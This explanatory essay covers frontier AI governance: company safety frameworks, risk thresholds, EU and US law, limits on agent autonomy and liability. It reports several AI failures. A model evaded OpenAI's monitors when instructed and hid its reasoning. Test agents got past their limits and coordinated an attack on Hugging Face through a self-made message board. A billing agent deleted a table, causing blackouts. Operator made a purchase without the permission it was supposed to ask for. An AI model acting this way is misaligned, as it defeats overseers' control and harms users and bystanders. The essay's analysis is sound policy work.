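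More capability can also weaken a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes succeeded when instructed to evade OpenAI's monitors. It was less likely than Sol to break rules, but a company can't assume that safeguards that worked for one model will work as well for a more capable one.

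OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### What Anthropic dropped

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards automatically if a model reached a certain capability, and not to train models beyond certain levels without them. In February 2026, it dropped the automatic pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, it would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as capable.

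Competition was one reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that if the company paused while others continued, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) explains that Anthropic had also found it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one.

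This is a problem for all capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues prefer them in practice because test results are more certain than risk estimates, but test results may still be too uncertain for an automatic rule. A company then needs a second rule for what to do when in doubt. OpenAI was in doubt about Astra on 7 August, and treated this doubt as a reason to tighten security before it had a final answer.

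Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and reports on risk every three to six months. One goal was to build an internal method that could get past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The company still has capability thresholds, and changed two of them before its August risk report.

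In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes agreements between companies and governments harder. Kaplan's argument has some force if rivals are less careful, but every company can make it. OpenAI had already announced in 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

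### How much risk will companies accept?

In December 2025, the most detailed assessment of company policies found that all were incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

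Some companies defined the harm they wanted to prevent. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the damage cost hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI set its limit at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But no company gave both a level of harm and the probability of that harm it would accept. In the worked example, this would mean defining a successful attack without choosing the probability of 0.001.

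Stelling and colleagues judged companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and a careful company may have a poor document. They work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write one of the frameworks. The scores also predate Anthropic's new policy. But probabilities are missing from the frameworks however the criteria are weighted.

Capability thresholds can also leave out some harms. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Widespread discrimination would usually fail at least one of these tests, since it is neither new nor immediate. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, want thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic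 disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They added such harms only after consulting other experts on their first draft. It is hard to find a suitable unit for these thresholds because damage to democratic norms, for example, is harder to count than deaths.

### What triggers a legal duty?

Laws rely more on compute and company size, which are easier to check than capability. The table compares the main laws with the two company policies.

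| Rule | Trigger | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Compute: more than 10²⁵ operations, or other criteria | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and protect it from attack |
| | Incident: a serious one | Record and report it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use, such as hiring or critical infrastructure | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
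| California's SB 53 | Compute above 10²⁶ operations and company revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| | Incident: a critical safety incident | Report it to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Compute, company size and incidents | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| OpenAI's framework | Capability: High or Critical | Add safeguards |
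| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Mainly the calendar, along with capability | Publish risk reports and work towards safety goals |

The EU rule presumes that a model above its compute threshold has "high impact capabilities", so it uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold but below the American ones. As Koessler and colleagues recommend, the EU uses its threshold to decide which models need scrutiny, and doesn't ban models that exceed it.

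Training compute is a particularly poor guide to the risk of agents. Osogami points out that much of their ability comes from reasoning they do after training, which the threshold doesn't count. The threshold also leaves out what an agent has access to. Training the agent in the billing example took the same amount of compute whether or not the electricity supplier gave it a password.

The EU AI Act also has rules based on how a system is used, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. An agent that controlled safety equipment on the electricity network would probably count as high-risk, but one that only moved billing records probably would not. The Act sets a kind of risk threshold for high-risk systems by requiring their remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no number.

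California's law makes company policies matter more because it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Many frameworks promise only that the company "may consider" a measure, or will take it "as appropriate". The law therefore encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer. European developers of the largest models can show that they comply with EU law by signing a code of practice, which sets criteria for their frameworks and so makes it harder to promise very little.

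### Limits on autonomy

Osogami, who works at IBM, proposes regulating agents by how many actions they may take in a row before a person has to step in. If experience showed that sequences of up to 99 actions were very safe, a regulator could allow 100 and wait for more evidence before allowing 101. Developers would submit a list of the actions an agent may take, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The limit might count only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a command to another program.

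The main objection is that a short sequence can do a lot of damage. The billing agent needed only one action to delete the table. Osogami accepts that length doesn't measure danger directly, but argues that an agent allowed to take more steps has more ways to cause harm. The permitted list would exclude dangerous individual actions, which would have helped the 900 households more than any limit on length.

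Groups of agents are harder to regulate this way. Osogami proposes counting their joint actions, but has no solution for agents that start cooperating without anyone planning it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so on a message board they had set up themselves, so nobody at OpenAI could count their joint actions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build the most autonomous agents. They divide AI systems into five levels according to how much of the program the model controls, from a model that only produces an output to one that can write and run new code beyond limits set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face, examined 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that giving up more control to an agent generally creates more risk, although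 it can also make the agent more useful. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could bring large economic gains and help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over AGI. A more practical objection to banning agents that operate beyond set limits is that a developer may not know whether an agent can do so. OpenAI had set limits for the agents in its July test, and the agents got past them. The reliability of such a ban therefore depends on the reliability of the limits.

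Both proposals also depend on agents stopping when they should. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) describes a failure by Operator, an early OpenAI agent. A user asked it to find the cheapest eggs at a nearby shop, and it bought a dozen for $31 without permission, although OpenAI had said Operator would ask before buying. More frequent checks might prevent such mistakes, but Joshi, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, notes that approving every step would remove most of the reason for having an agent.

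### Liability

Liability law applies after an agent has caused harm, so it doesn't depend on predicting which agents are dangerous. A court decides who pays, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. Joshi points out that most developers try to avoid liability by supplying agents "as is", or by calling them research previews while including them in expensive subscriptions. The EU has dropped a proposed directive that would have let consumers sue for damage caused by the fault of AI developers, providers or users.

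The main objection is that developers can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose technology. Koessler and colleagues raise this objection when discussing risk thresholds, and compare AI to electricity. They note that the law normally requires more than proof that the harm would not have happened without the product. They think the case for holding the developer responsible is strongest when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the victims. But as with the supplier's blackouts, the damage in such cases may be more than the developer can pay.

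In the billing example, the supplier stands between the developer and the households. It chose to share its password and let the agent work overnight without checks, so it is the obvious company to sue. But the developer may have known from its tests that the agent sometimes deleted tables that looked like duplicates. A court could make the supplier compensate the households, and let it recover some of the money from the developer if the developer had not disclosed those results.
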